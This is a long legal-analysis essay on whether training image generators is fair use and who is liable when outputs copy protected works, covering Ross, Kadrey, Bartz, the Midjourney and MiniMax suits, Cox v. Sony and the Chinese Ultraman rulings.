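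The ruling doesn't decide any case about generative AI, and it doesn't bind the courts in California, where most of the image cases are. But its reasoning about purpose doesn't depend on Ross's system being non-generative. If anything, that fact should have helped Ross, because its users saw neither a headnote nor a substitute for one. Image generators give customers pictures that they may use in place of an illustrator's. Developers can fairly reply that Ross copied one company's work to compete directly with it, while a general image generator draws on billions of pictures and has many uses. The Third Circuit also isn't hostile to copying in general. In April 2026, in *ASTM v. UpCodes*, it held that a website was probably entitled to republish technical standards word for word because they had become part of building codes and the site's purpose was to tell people what the law was.

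### The Copyright Office and the Justice Department

The U.S. Copyright Office released a pre-publication version of its report on AI training in May 2025. Jenner & Block's *US Copyright Office Releases “Pre-Publication Version” of Report on Copyright Issues* quotes its finding that training a general model on a large and diverse collection "will often be transformative". But the Office added that "training alone is rarely the ultimate purpose", so a court must also consider what the developer does with the model.

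In the Office's example, a model trained on sound recordings to generate new ones is meant to serve the same listeners as the originals, whereas a model that removes distortion from recordings has a more distinct purpose. The same contrast applies to a model that generates comics and one that cleans up scans of old comics. Because models learn how authors select and arrange their material, the Office also rejected the argument that training makes no use of a work's expression. In its view, a developer goes beyond established fair use if it makes commercial use of vast numbers of works to produce competing content, especially if it obtained the works illegally.

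President Trump dismissed the head of the Office, Shira Perlmutter, the day after the report came out, and she is challenging the dismissal. The U.S. Department of Justice told the court in the OpenAI case that her views on the law deserve no deference.

The US Department of Justice filed its own statement on 1 September 2026. According to Claims Journal's *Government Backs OpenAI in New York Times Copyright Case* (2026), this was apparently the first time the government had taken a side in the AI-training cases. Fischer and Flynn (2026) reported in *Scoop* that the filing also surprised key agencies. REVERA's *US DOJ Backs OpenAI in Copyright Case* points out that such a statement doesn't bind the court. It sets out the government's position, and this one was filed just before the judge was due to consider fair use.

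Sag observes that the Department bases its conclusion on separating training from outputs. On this view, training is a separate use, meant to build a model that can recognise patterns and respond to requests. If the model later reproduces somebody's article, that is another use, which a court can judge when it happens. Law360's *Thomson Reuters Says DOJ AI Stance Doesn't Back Ross* reports that when Ross pointed the Third Circuit to the Department's statement, Thomson Reuters replied that the statement didn't support Ross. Four weeks after the Department filed the statement, the Third Circuit looked beyond the training to the product, as the Copyright Office had done.

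The Third Circuit's approach is more convincing. Developers train image generators to make pictures, so it makes little sense to describe the purpose of training without mentioning them. The Department is right that a developer shouldn't lose fair use for all of its training because a few users extract near-copies. A court can avoid that result by considering the ordinary uses the developer built the product for and judging unusual outputs separately.

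Music Business Worldwide's *Donald Trump's administration just sided with OpenAI in a key fair use* emphasises that the Department wrote about text. The Department's statement mentions pictures once, among the public benefits. A writer with little money can generate an image to go with an article, "which otherwise might require a photographer or license". This benefits the writer, but the Department is also admitting that the generated picture does the photographer's job, which is the kind of shared purpose that counted against the Warhol Foundation.

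### Which reasons carry over to pictures

No US court is known to have decided whether training an image generator is fair use, and the question is still open in *Andersen*. Until a court rules, people can only judge the developers' argument by how well its premises apply to pictures.

The claim that training extracts patterns is true of most pictures. The Department lists vocabulary, syntax and knowledge as things a language model learns from text. An image model learns comparable things from photographs of rooftops, such as how wet stone reflects light and how a leaping body bends. Copyright protects none of these. But the model can also learn a protected character, such as the masked heroine, without memorising any one picture of her. Stable Diffusion's makers favoured pictures that scored highly for attractiveness, which suggests they wanted the artists' choices as well as facts about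 the world.

The argument from necessity combines two claims, that a developer needs whole pictures and that it needs unlicensed ones. The first is true, because a fragment of a panel can't teach a model about composition, but it doesn't show that the developer needs that particular panel, or any picture without a licence. Ross lost on a similar point because it could have used free material. Image developers have alternatives too, as ImageAI and CommonCanvas show. But the Cornell researchers compared CommonCanvas with a model from 2022, so a developer could still argue that today's best quality requires more pictures than it can license, though it would have to prove this. Developers of language models have a better case for needing unlicensed works, because their models need to absorb knowledge that may appear in only a few books or articles.

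Image generators also benefit the public. People who can't draw can illustrate a story or show a builder what they want, and a small film crew can try out a shot before paying for it. In *Google v. Oracle* (2021), the Supreme Court allowed judges to weigh such benefits against the copyright owner's losses. But some of the Department's reasons are weaker for image generators. It emphasises national security, but its examples, such as analysing intelligence, have little to do with generating comics. It also warns that only the largest technology companies could afford licences for text, but CommonCanvas suggests that small developers of image generators can at least enter the market without unlicensed pictures.

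The premise about purpose carries over least well. Someone who asks a chatbot to translate an email or fix a spreadsheet isn't using it in place of a novel. Most of what people ask of an image generator is a picture, and pictures are what illustrators and photographers sell. How close the purposes are still depends on the product. Applying *Warhol* and *Ross* to four training projects gives roughly these results:

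| Training project | Purpose of the copied pictures | Purpose of the product | Likely result on the first factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| A program that finds storm damage in photographs of roofs | To illustrate articles and advertisements | To detect damage; it makes no pictures | Favours the developer |
| A general assistant that describes, edits and makes pictures | Many | Many, including some of the same ones | Uncertain |
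| An image service trained on a stock agency's photographs and sold to the same advertisers | To illustrate articles and advertisements | The same | Favours the agency |
| A LoRA that a fan trains on twenty panels and sells | To show the heroine to readers | To draw the heroine | Favours the publisher |

Most of the money is in general products like the one in the second row. A judge who treats training as a use of its own, as Alsup did, would probably find it transformative. One who follows the Third Circuit would ask how often customers use the product instead of licensing a photograph or hiring an illustrator. The developers' records of what customers ask for would be the best evidence, and artists who sue can demand to see them.

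## Fair use and harm to the market for the originals

When customers use a generator instead of licensing a photograph or hiring an illustrator, the copyright owner or illustrator loses income. Under the fourth fair-use factor, a court decides whether that loss counts against the developer. The statute defines this factor as the effect of the use on "the potential market for or value of the copyrighted work". Courts also consider what would happen if everybody copied as the defendant did. Only harm from substitution counts, where people use the new work in place of the original, so sales that a comic loses because of a harsh review don't count.

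In 1985 the Supreme Court called the effect on the original's market "undoubtedly the single most important element of fair use". Judge Bibas gave it the same rank in *Ross*. Sag considers that ranking a mistake because the Supreme Court has avoided a fixed ranking of the factors in its later decisions.

### Three kinds of lost income

Copyright owners complain of three different losses:

| Kind of harm | Illustrator | Comics publisher | Film studio |
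|---|---|---|---|
| Direct substitution: an output replaces a particular work | People print a generated near-copy of a fox drawing instead of buying the print | Fans generate posters of the masked heroine instead of buying official ones | A magazine runs a generated near-copy of a still it would have licensed |
| Lost licence fees: the developer doesn't pay for training | A developer trains on the illustrator's portfolio for free | A developer copies an archive that the publisher was offering for training | A developer trains on film frames without a licence |
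| Market dilution: a flood of competing works that copy nothing protected | Card companies fill their catalogues with other, generated foxes | Generated superhero comics crowd the publisher's titles out of online shops | Generated thrillers compete with the studio's for viewers |

Lost licence fees are payments a developer would have made, whereas direct substitution and dilution are lost sales to readers, viewers or art buyers. In direct substitution, the output takes protected expression, as a generated poster of the heroine does. A poster of some other masked crime-fighter doesn't take that expression, so it counts as dilution even if the publisher loses the same sale.

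Courts readily accept direct substitution as harm. They disagree about dilution and lost fees.

### *Kadrey v. Meta*

Thirteen authors, including the comedian Sarah Silverman, sued Meta for training its Llama language models on pirated copies of their books. Judge Vince Chhabria of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled for Meta in his *Order Denying the Plaintiffs' Motion for Partial Summary Judgment* (2025), but most of what he wrote about market harm favours copyright owners.

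The authors could not rely on direct substitution, because neither side's expert could get Llama to reproduce more than 50 words and punctuation marks from any of their books. Chhabria also rejected their claim to lost training fees. He called dilution the "potentially winning argument". He reasoned that copyright exists to preserve the incentive to create, and that somebody who buys a generated romance novel instead of a human author's has replaced one with the other, even if the two share no sentences. In his view, courts could ignore this effect in the past because a single similar book barely reduces another's sales, but a language model can produce millions of competing works in a tiny fraction of the time. He distinguished *Sega* because the model writes better for having been trained on the authors' expression, whereas the games in *Sega* competed without benefiting from the creative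 part of the copied code.

The judge expected the harm to vary. Generated mysteries probably wouldn't hurt Agatha Christie's sales, but they could keep the next Agatha Christie from being noticed. He thought pictures would be especially exposed, because a model that produces good ones on request would probably take much of the demand for them. This was a prediction, since the case was about books and nobody had offered evidence on pictures.

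Meta won because the authors had barely raised the point. Their complaint never mentioned dilution, and neither did their own motion for judgment. They relied on an expert who briefly cited articles about AI-written books flooding Amazon. Meta's expert, by contrast, had examined sales and found no discernible effect from the release of Llama 3, at least in the period shortly afterwards. Chhabria listed what was missing:

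1. whether Llama itself could write such books;
2. whether the generated books competed with these authors' books;
3. how many sales they took;
4. how the threat would differ if Meta had been unable to copy the authors' books.

A developer has to prove fair use, so in theory Meta carried the burden. But once Meta produced evidence of no harm, the authors couldn't rebut it with speculation. Chhabria admitted that his conclusion "may be in significant tension with reality". He added that the question would have gone to a jury if the authors had presented any evidence of market dilution that a jury could have used.

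The ruling binds only those thirteen authors. Chhabria decided for Meta, so his approval of the dilution theory wasn't necessary to the result, and other judges can disagree.

### Training schoolchildren to write

Judge Alsup had already disagreed in *Bartz*. In the *Order on Fair Use* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2025), he assumed that training would lead to an explosion of competing works but held that this didn't matter, because the Copyright Act doesn't protect authors against competition. He wrote that the complaint was no different from objecting to "training schoolchildren to write well". Chhabria replied that teaching children is nothing like building a product that lets one person generate countless works.

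On the principle, Chhabria seems to me to have the better argument, though Alsup has a valid point about competition. The illustrator couldn't sue a card company over generated foxes that resemble none of the illustrator's drawings, and a rule against dilution can look like a way of protecting a genre or a style. But the illustrator's claim is against the developer, which copied the drawings, and the court has to decide whether to excuse that copying. A developer that trained only on licensed or very old pictures could flood the market with foxes and owe the illustrator nothing. The U.S. Copyright Office also counted dilution as market harm in its 2025 report.

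The harder objection is that the harm is difficult to trace to the copying of any one owner's work. Sag (2026) calls individual rights "a poor fit" for "speculative collective harms" in *Brief of Amicus Curiae Professor Matthew Sag*, which supports neither side in the OpenAI litigation. One illustrator's 300 drawings among billions of pictures change a generator very little, and without them it would produce the same mass of competing pictures. Courts can partly address this by considering widespread copying, which treats all the unlicensed pictures together, but each owner must still show that their own market suffers. Sag accepts that indirect substitution may count in appropriate circumstances, so he and Chhabria disagree less than it first appears.

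### Is a lost training fee a real loss?

If a critic prints the rooftop panel in a review without permission, the publisher could say that it lost the fee the critic should have paid. But the critic owes a fee only if the use is unfair, so a court that counts the fee as lost has already assumed that the use is unfair. Any copyright owner could make the same argument in any fair-use case.

Both San Francisco judges accepted this circularity objection. Chhabria followed Ninth Circuit precedent that lost licence fees for a transformative use don't count as market harm, so it didn't matter to him whether anyone sells training licences. Alsup assumed that a market for these licences could develop, but held that the authors had no right to it.

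Copyright owners reply that a licensing market now exists. Their best precedent is *American Geophysical Union v. Texaco* (1994), in which the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court for New York, ruled against an oil company whose scientists photocopied journal articles. Publishers already sold photocopying licences through a clearing house, and the court counted the lost fees as market harm. It avoided circular reasoning by counting only losses in markets that were traditional, reasonable or likely to develop.

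The Copyright Alliance (2026), in a brief filed against OpenAI on 29 October, argues that robust markets for training licences exist. Its examples include agreements between music companies and Stability AI, and one between Getty Images and the AI search company Perplexity. The Getty agreement is weak evidence because it covers showing Getty's pictures to Perplexity's users, and a court can infer little about the price of training licences from the price of display. ImageAI's use of licensed Shutterstock pictures is a better example.

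Sag's brief, filed the same day, argues that licences which give access to material or avoid a lawsuit don't establish a broader market, and that nobody can license content at the scale of the internet. Chhabria, however, thought developers would find a way to pay for books if they were as valuable for training as Meta said. Meta had discussed spending up to $100 million on licences before it turned to pirate libraries. It gave up on licensing partly because individual authors, not publishers, generally held the training rights, and only one publisher had quoted a price. A comics publisher that owns its archive as works made for hire could sell training rights to all of it in one contract.

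Even a large market wouldn't fully answer the objection. Some developers pay because they fear losing in court, and many would stop paying if courts held that all training was fair use. The size of the market therefore depends partly on the ruling it is supposed to support. In *Texaco*, the court had a separate reason to think a fee was due, since the photocopies served much the same purpose as extra copies of the journal. In *Ross*, Bibas wrote that an effect on a potential market for AI training data "is enough", but he also had a separate reason, because he had found that Ross meant to build a substitute for Westlaw.

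Lost fees therefore strengthen an owner's case when the use and the original already have similar purposes, but they help little once a judge has found training highly transformative. I would make an exception for an agency that sells captioned picture sets specifically for training, because a developer who copies such a set without paying is directly substituting the copy for the agency's product.

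### What has happened to illustrators and image sellers

Demand for freelance work rises and falls for many reasons, so a drop after 2022 doesn't by itself show that AI generators caused it. The better studies compare demand for work that AI could readily do with demand for work it could do less well.

*Who Is AI Replacing?* (2025), by Ozge Demirci, Jonas Hannane and Xinrong Zhu, analyses more than a million job posts on a large freelancing platform from July 2021 to July 2023. After image generators arrived, posts for graphic design and 3D modelling fell by 17% relative to posts for work that relied more on manual skills. Job posts don't measure income directly, and an illustrator with regular clients may never answer one. But 17% is a large fall for about a year, and the generators of 2023 were far worse than today's.

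Xiang Hui, Oren Reshef and Luofeng Zhou studied individual freelancers on Upwork in 2024. They, too, found fewer jobs and lower earnings among people who sold image work, compared with those in less exposed occupations.

The closest evidence for stock pictures comes from Samuel Goldberg and Tai Lam's *Generative AI in Equilibrium* (2025), which studied a large online image marketplace before and after it began to accept AI-generated pictures. The number of pictures for sale rose sharply, the number of human-made ones fell, and buyers gained from the wider choice. This is close to what Chhabria described, but in a market for pictures instead of books.

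Some artists benefit from image generators. Eric Zhou and Dokyun Lee (2024) analysed more than four million works on an art-sharing site and found that users who adopted the generators produced about 25% more, and that viewers marked their work as a favourite more often. However, favourites aren't income, and a gain for adopters doesn't compensate an artist who refuses to use a generator.

Trade bodies report larger effects, but their surveys can't show what would have happened without AI. In January 2024 the Society of Authors, a British trade union, surveyed its members and other authors on generative AI and received about 800 replies. Of the illustrators, 26% said they had already lost work to generative AI and 37% said their income had fallen in value because of it. People who have lost work have more reason to answer such a survey, and illustrators often can't know why a client stopped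 hiring them. The figures are useful evidence that artists believe they have lost work to generators, but they don't measure how much work was lost.

One gap between this research and the fourth factor is that the studies measure the effect of image generators arriving, while the legal question is about copying protected pictures to train them. Suppose a generator trained only on licensed pictures would have cut the job posts by 12%. Unlicensed training would then account for only 5 of the 17 percentage points. None of these studies estimates how much of the drop is due to unlicensed training. Developers can point to CommonCanvas and argue that most of the harm would have happened anyway, but that argument is hard to reconcile with their claim that they needed the unlicensed pictures.

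The other gap is that the statute refers to the market for the copyrighted work, meaning the pictures the developer copied, while a commission is for a picture that doesn't exist yet. An illustrator who loses commissions has, in effect, lost wages, and connecting that loss to the older drawings requires Chhabria's broad view of incentives. A stock seller doesn't have this problem, because a buyer who generates a picture of a fox has passed over one already in the catalogue.

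### The studios' own use of AI

Film studios have better sales records than illustrators, but a defendant can demand more than those records. In *Disney v. Midjourney*, Midjourney asked for documents on how Disney, Universal and Warner Bros. develop and use generative AI, and for every prompt their lawyers had tried while preparing the complaints. Magistrate Judge Joel Richlin ruled on the requests on 15 June 2026. *Midjourney can't force Disney to disclose the prompts it used*, by the law professor Tushnet, gives a detailed account.

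Richlin considered the studios' approval of AI-generated pictures or video relevant to market harm if the material was intended for consumers and featured the works in the lawsuit. The studios must produce documents sufficient to show any such approval. They must also produce documents on developing or training tools to make such material, including the datasets, which he considered relevant to industry custom. He refused discovery on AI tools not meant for consumers.

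He also rejected Midjourney's argument that studios have conceded such tools are transformative by building similar ones. He relied on *Warhol*, which ties fairness to the purpose of each use, but Tushnet objects that the purpose here would be the same and only the user would differ.

The line between consumer products and internal tools makes some sense for the fourth factor. If Disney sells generated pictures of Darth Vader, Midjourney's pictures compete with them directly. If a Disney employee uses a generator to plan a shot, that is weak evidence of whether people still want to buy *Star Wars* posters. But internal tools could matter to licence fees. A studio has helped to prove that a licensing market exists if it paid for other people's pictures to train its own model, but has undermined its complaint about Midjourney if it took them for free.

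Midjourney asked the district judge, John Kronstadt, to review the ruling. In its 29 June filing, the company said that if the studios train on others' works without a licence, this is "powerful evidence" that the industry regards the practice as fair use (Grant, *Midjourney strikes back*, 2026). The company also sees no basis for separating public from internal uses (Mealey's, *Midjourney Urges 2nd Look At Movie Industry AI Use Discovery Ruling*, 2026). At a hearing on 17 August, Kronstadt questioned the limits on discovery and suggested that the studios' practices could bear on licensing markets (Daily Journal, *Midjourney presses studios for broader AI discovery in copyright case*, 2026). No decision on the request is known.

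Richlin let the studios withhold the prompts and outputs they had left out of their complaints, because these would reveal the lawyers' thinking. This is the part of the ruling Tushnet criticizes most. Many people think it matters how hard it was to make a generator produce an infringing picture, and the failed attempts would help to show that. To her, the ruling seems to exclude questions about probability and safeguards from a fair-use dispute, which she calls "directionally wrong". She suggests that a defendant could first show that it tried to prevent such pictures, and the plaintiff would then have to show that the safeguards failed, perhaps without disclosing its lawyers' tests. Shumaker's *AI Copyright Showdown* reports that the court allowed limited discovery about safeguards, which may meet part of her concern.

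The lawyers' failed prompts matter less to the question of market harm than she suggests. The case involves tens of millions of subscriber prompts connected with the studios' works, and the parties were finalising a method for sampling them. If 60% of a random sample of 10,000 outputs showed a recognisable character, the true share would very probably be within one percentage point of that. Such a sample shows what paying customers received, which a court needs to know to judge whether they had less reason to buy from the studios.

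### What one artist would have to prove

Take the illustrator with 300 animal drawings, who sells prints and licenses the drawings to card companies.

To prove direct substitution, an illustrator needs outputs that copy protected expression from identifiable drawings. A near-copy that the illustrator got by typing an exact caption proves that the generator can make one, but not that the illustrator lost a sale. To prove a lost sale, the illustrator would want the developer's records of what ordinary users generated, or a former client who admits using an output instead of a licensed drawing.

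To prove lost training fees, the illustrator needs different evidence, such as signed licences, offers from developers, or payments to comparable illustrators for comparable pictures. None of the thirteen authors in *Kadrey* had licensed a book for training or been asked to. An illustrator with a signed offer must still persuade the judge that the circularity objection doesn't apply, most plausibly by showing that the developer built its product to supply the same card companies.

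Dilution takes the most work. The illustrator has to fill the gaps that Chhabria listed, starting with sales. A simple comparison is

effect = change in exposed sales − change in comparison sales

Suppose the illustrator's fox licences fell by 40%, from 200 to 120 a year, on a marketplace that accepts generated pictures, while licences for the same kind of drawing fell by 15% on a similar marketplace that bans them. The difference of 25 percentage points is a first estimate of the harm from generated pictures, provided licences would otherwise have changed by the same percentage on both marketplaces.

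The illustrator would then have to connect that harm to the defendant's generator, for example by showing that most of the competing foxes came from it. The last step is to measure the effect of the copying. An expert could show card buyers foxes from two generators, one trained with protected illustrations and one without, and count how often they would pay for each. A developer is much better placed than an illustrator to run that test because it has the models.

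Harm to the market is harder to prove when sales are small. An illustrator whose licence sales fell from 20 to 12 in a year has lost 40%, but sales that low can easily change by eight from one year to the next by chance. To rule out chance, the illustrator would have to pool records with dozens of others who sell similar work, and the developer would reply that readers of a popular webcomic and buyers of cards with foxes on them belong to different markets.

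## Who is liable when an output copies a protected work

A subscriber pays Midjourney $10 a month, types "Yoda with lightsaber, IMAX" and receives a picture of Yoda. If the picture takes enough of the character to infringe and fair use doesn't excuse it, Disney could sue the subscriber. But a judgment against one fan wouldn't stop anyone else from making the same picture, so Disney would rather sue Midjourney. Whether Disney can win that suit depends on who made the copy. If the subscriber made it, the outcome depends on what Midjourney intended, controlled and earned.

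A direct infringer personally does something the law reserves to the copyright owner, such as copying the work or displaying it in public, and ignorance is no defence. A company can also be liable for somebody else's infringement, which lawyers call secondary liability. The Copyright Act has no explicit rule on secondary liability, so judges developed contributory and vicarious liability, as the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Limits Secondary Copyright Liability for Internet Service Providers* (2026) explains.

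| Form of liability | What the owner must prove | The picture of Yoda |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | The defendant copied, displayed or distributed the work | Midjourney's computers made the picture, but the subscriber asked for it |
| Contributory | Somebody else infringed, and the defendant intended its service to be used that way | Disney needs evidence that Midjourney encouraged such pictures or built its service for them |
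| Vicarious | Somebody else infringed, and the defendant could supervise that person and profited directly | Midjourney can block prompts, and it charges for pictures |

Inducement means taking active steps to encourage infringement, such as advertising a product's ability to copy films. It is a way to prove the intent that contributory liability requires. In a case over Eminem's songs, a court dismissed inducement as a separate claim for this reason, according to Loeb & Loeb's *Eight Mile Style, LLC et al. v. Meta Platforms, Inc. et al* (2026).

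Both kinds of secondary liability require that someone else actually infringed. In 2025 a court dismissed music publishers' secondary claims against Anthropic because the publishers had alleged only that unidentified users might ask Claude for lyrics. The court allowed them to amend the claims (Loeb & Loeb's *Concord Music Group, Inc. v. Anthropic PBC* (2025)). Copyright owners who sue an image generator's developer on these grounds therefore need examples from real users as well as the pictures their own lawyers generated.

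### Who made the copy

American courts hold a company directly liable only if its own conduct caused the copying. In *VHT v. Zillow* (2019), a case about photographs on a property website, the Ninth Circuit said a company can do this by selecting the material, instigating the copying, or exercising control beyond the general running of its site.

Midjourney's best precedent is *Cartoon Network v. CSC Holdings* (2008), a case about a cable company that let customers record programmes on machines in the company's building. The Second Circuit, in New York, held that the customer who pressed the button made the copy, much as a customer who operates a photocopier in a shop does. On this view, a subscriber who asks Midjourney for a picture of Yoda is the one who makes the copy.

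The comparison is imperfect because the cable customer picked an existing programme for the machine to record, whereas Midjourney's subscriber typed four words and the company's model generated the ears, the robe and the face. The prompt "Superhero fight scene" produced Spider-Man, and "Pixar" produced Sulley from *Monsters, Inc.* Neither prompt named the character, so it is hard to say the subscriber selected him. Robert Rosenberg, a lawyer quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Disney's Output Focus Puts Fresh Spin on AI Copyright Litigation* (2025), distinguishes Midjourney from YouTube because "Midjourney created the work."

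The case for holding the AI provider directly liable is stronger the less the user contributes. A user who uploads a film still and asks for the same scene at night has chosen the work and supplied its expression, which is much closer to using a photocopier.

Midjourney also shows subscribers' pictures to the public in a gallery on its website. The studios say it curates this gallery. If they can prove that, Midjourney is responsible for displaying the pictures even if its subscribers made them.

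### The complaint against Midjourney

Disney and Universal sued Midjourney in Los Angeles on 11 June 2025. Their *Complaint for Direct Copyright Infringement and Secondary Copyright Infringement* (2025) calls the service a "virtual vending machine" and sets the results of 31 prompts beside official pictures of the studios' characters. Most of the prompts name a character or film, and several include the term "screencap" or "movie still". The studios also reproduce Marcus and Southen's experiments, in which the prompt "yellow 3d cartoon character with goggles and overalls" produced the Minions and the single word "screencap" produced Spider-Man, Loki and Elsa.

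The studios didn't register Yoda or Elsa separately, so they rely on the registrations of the films and programmes in which the characters appear. Two lists attached to the complaint identify these works, their registration numbers and the characters in them.

The studios' main claim is direct infringement. They allege that Midjourney copied their works for training, that its model contains copies of them, and that the company reproduces, displays and distributes their characters whenever it delivers a picture. They claim secondary infringement only in the alternative, in case Midjourney argues that its subscribers are the infringers.

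The studios argue that Midjourney is vicariously liable because it controls its training data and can reject prompts, as it already does for nudity and violence, and because it profits when their characters attract subscribers. Their claim of contributory liability relies on letters they sent before suing. Midjourney told Disney in December 2024 that it was reviewing the letter, but according to the studios it sent nothing further and never answered Universal. It released a new version of its model in April 2025.

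The studios also searched Midjourney's gallery for 32 names, such as "Iron Man" and "Shrek", and found subscribers' pictures of their characters for every name. The gallery also shows the prompts, so a visitor can copy one and get a similar picture. These pictures show what real users generated, which is the evidence missing from the case against Anthropic.

Warner Bros. and DC Comics filed their own suit against Midjourney in September 2025. Judge John Kronstadt approved consolidating the two cases that November, according to PacerMonitor's docket for *Warner Bros Entertainment Inc et al v Midjourney, Inc*.

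### Midjourney's defences

Midjourney's first defence is that training is fair use. *Defendant's Answer to Complaint* (2025) cites *Kadrey* and *Bartz* in support. Those rulings were about training, so they are much less useful for defending the images of Yoda that Midjourney generates.

Midjourney also blames its users. It says that its terms of service prohibit infringement and that a picture's similarity to an existing work isn't enough to prove infringement, according to PetaPixel's *Midjourney Accuses Disney of Trying 'Have It Both Ways' with AI*. The second point has some merit, because a subscriber may be making a parody or a teacher may want a picture for a lesson on film design, and the company can't always tell the purpose from the prompt.

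According to Bloomberg Government, Midjourney says that it can't actively police tens of millions of users and that the studios should have sent takedown notices. The Digital Millennium Copyright Act protects some online services from liability for material that their users store, if the services remove it when notified and have a policy of cutting off repeat infringers. Lawyers disagree about whether Midjourney qualifies. The protection was written for services such as YouTube, where users upload finished files, and it suits Midjourney's gallery better than its image generator. Removing a picture of Shrek from the gallery doesn't stop another subscriber from generating a new one within a minute.

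Midjourney's third defence is that the studios use its service themselves. It says that "many dozens" of its subscribers have email addresses connected to Disney and Universal, and that visual-effects firms working for the studios use it widely. It accuses the studios of trying to "have it both ways". Tushnet notes that Midjourney also pleads unclean hands, a doctrine under which a court can refuse certain remedies to a party that has behaved wrongly in the same matter. The June 2026 discovery ruling concerned the studios' use of AI. But a studio employee who plans a film set with Midjourney has not given Midjourney permission to sell pictures of Elsa, so this argument seems better suited to the dispute over training than to the one over outputs.

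### The order on training data

The studios will soon be able to examine what Midjourney trained on. Magistrate Judge Joel Richlin approved an agreement between the two sides on 29 September 2026, according to PayAuthors' *Magistrate judge approves a protocol* (2026). Midjourney must copy all the images and videos used to train its video model and versions 4 to 8 of its image model into cloud storage that the studios' lawyers and experts control. The copy must include captions and other data about the files. A named person must declare under penalty of perjury that nothing is missing, and the studios may question that person. The two sides share the cost.

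The files should show how many of the studios' pictures Midjourney copied and perhaps where it got them. The captions may matter even more to liability for outputs. If thousands of film frames are labelled "Yoda", the studios can argue that Midjourney knowingly trained its model to draw him by name. If most pictures have no caption, or only the alt-text from a website, Midjourney can more easily describe the likeness as a by-product of training on the web.

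### *Cox v. Sony*

Copyright owners have had a harder time proving contributory liability since 25 March 2026, when the Supreme Court decided *Cox Communications v. Sony Music Entertainment*. Record companies had notified Cox, an internet provider, about subscribers who were downloading music illegally, and Cox kept some of the repeat offenders as customers. A jury had ordered Cox to pay $1 billion.

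Before this decision, lower courts held companies liable for knowing about an infringement and materially contributing to it. The Supreme Court rejected that rule. The copyright owner must now prove intent by showing either that the company induced the infringement or that its service is "tailored to" infringement. Providing a service to the public while knowing that some people will use it to infringe is not enough.

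The two ways come from older cases. In *Sony v. Universal* (1984), the Court protected the maker of a video recorder because people could use the device lawfully, for instance to record a programme and watch it later. In *MGM v. Grokster* (2005), it held a file-sharing company liable for promoting its software to people who wanted to copy music and films. All nine justices agreed that Cox should win, but Justices Sotomayor and Jackson objected that the majority had limited secondary liability unnecessarily. They would have left room for other theories, such as aiding and abetting.

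In July Midjourney asked Kronstadt to reject the contributory claim on the pleadings, without hearing evidence. Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Citing Supreme Court's decision in Cox, Midjourney asks for judgment* (2026) notes that OpenAI had succeeded with the same strategy. Midjourney argues that the studios describe nothing it did to actively encourage infringement. The studios replied in August that their complaints are "replete with allegations" of intent and that the motion ignores vicarious liability, according to MLex's *Warner, Disney oppose judgment in US copyright case against Midjourney* (2026). Midjourney answered that the studios rely on unreasonable inferences and on the conduct of third parties (MLex's *Midjourney replies, supports of judgment vs. Disney, Warner US copyright claims* (2026)). PayAuthors listed the motion as pending on 17 October, and no later decision is known.

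Midjourney has a good chance on this claim. Its service has many lawful uses, so the studios can hardly show that it is tailored to infringement. The letters prove knowledge, but knowledge alone is no longer enough. The missing filters aren't enough either, because *Grokster* treated a failure to filter as evidence of intent only alongside other evidence. The studios' remaining evidence is the gallery. A jury could regard it as encouragement if Midjourney chose to promote pictures of Iron Man together with the prompts that made them, though the inference is weaker if software merely displayed whatever subscribers had made.

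Courts may also look at particular features instead of the whole product. Frankfurt Kurnit's *How Courts Are Starting to Apply Cox* reports that a contributory claim against the chip company NVIDIA survived after *Cox* because NVIDIA's toolkit allegedly included scripts that fetched a dataset containing pirated books and prepared it for training. The studios would need to find something similarly specific in Midjourney's service, such as a preset for Marvel characters.

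Even if Midjourney won its motion completely, the case would continue on the direct claims over training and outputs. *Cox* protects companies from liability for what their users do, but it does not settle whether Midjourney makes the pictures itself.

The Supreme Court also did not change the rules on vicarious liability. The lower court had already found Cox not vicariously liable because subscribers paid a flat fee whatever they downloaded, so Cox didn't profit directly from infringement. Midjourney charges partly by use. Its basic plan costs $10 for about 200 pictures, or 5 cents each. Extra computing time costs $4 an hour and a picture takes about a minute, so each extra picture of Yoda brings in nearly 7 cents. The more expensive plans include unlimited slow generation, which looks more like Cox's flat fee. In the Ninth Circuit, a copyright owner can also prove a direct benefit by showing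 that the infringing material attracts customers. The studios cite online posts in which subscribers exchange prompts for the studios' characters, but evidence of why people subscribed would be stronger.

### The suit against MiniMax

The same studios have a better case for inducement against MiniMax, the Chinese company behind the video generator Hailuo AI. They sued it in September 2025. MiniMax had marketed Hailuo as a "Hollywood studio in your pocket" and used generated pictures of the studios' superheroes in its advertisements, some of which ran through paid partnerships with Instagram users.

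Specialists told the studios that delivering the court papers in China and Singapore could take 8 to 24 months, and in December the judge threatened to dismiss the suit because 90 days had passed (Bloomberg Government's *Disney, Warner Urge Judge Against Tossing AI-Copyright Lawsuit*). Two companies connected with the service then challenged the court's authority over them. Judge Stanley Blumenfeld refused to dismiss the case in May 2026, finding that an application to register MINIMAX as an American trademark was enough of a link to the United States at this stage, according to Loeb & Loeb's *Disney Enterprises, Inc. v. Minimax* (2026).

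Blumenfeld also allowed the direct and contributory claims to proceed. He found it plausible that Hailuo readily produces infringing images, based on pictures the studios' lawyers generated, and he found inducement plausible based on the advertisements. His order includes one of the alleged copies, a picture of R2-D2 and C-3PO (Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Judge Blumenfeld Jr. rejects motions to dismiss* (2026)). The studios still have to prove their allegations, and the May decision is the latest reported.

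The ruling shows how much advertising can matter after *Cox*. If two companies sold equally capable generators, only the one that used Darth Vader in its advertising might be liable for what its users made. This gives companies a reason not to advertise that their models can produce such characters, but no reason to prevent the models from producing them. Direct and vicarious liability are therefore more useful to a copyright owner who wants companies to add filters.

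### The Ultraman cases in China

Chinese courts have put more weight on the precautions companies took. In February 2024 the Guangzhou Internet Court ruled on a website that generated pictures of Ultraman when users asked for him. The site had bought access to another company's model, but the court held that the site itself had copied and adapted the character. The court also noted that the site had no complaints channel and didn't warn users about infringement. It ordered the site to filter prompts and pay 10,000 yuan, about $1,400. It refused to order the deletion of training data because the site hadn't trained the model.

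In the Hangzhou case over Ultraman LoRAs, the court did not treat the hosting platform as a direct infringer because users had trained the files. It held the platform liable for contributory infringement because the platform should have known that users were infringing. Ultraman is famous, the pictures were easy to find on the site, and the platform earned money from the service without taking reasonable precautions. The court awarded 30,000 yuan.

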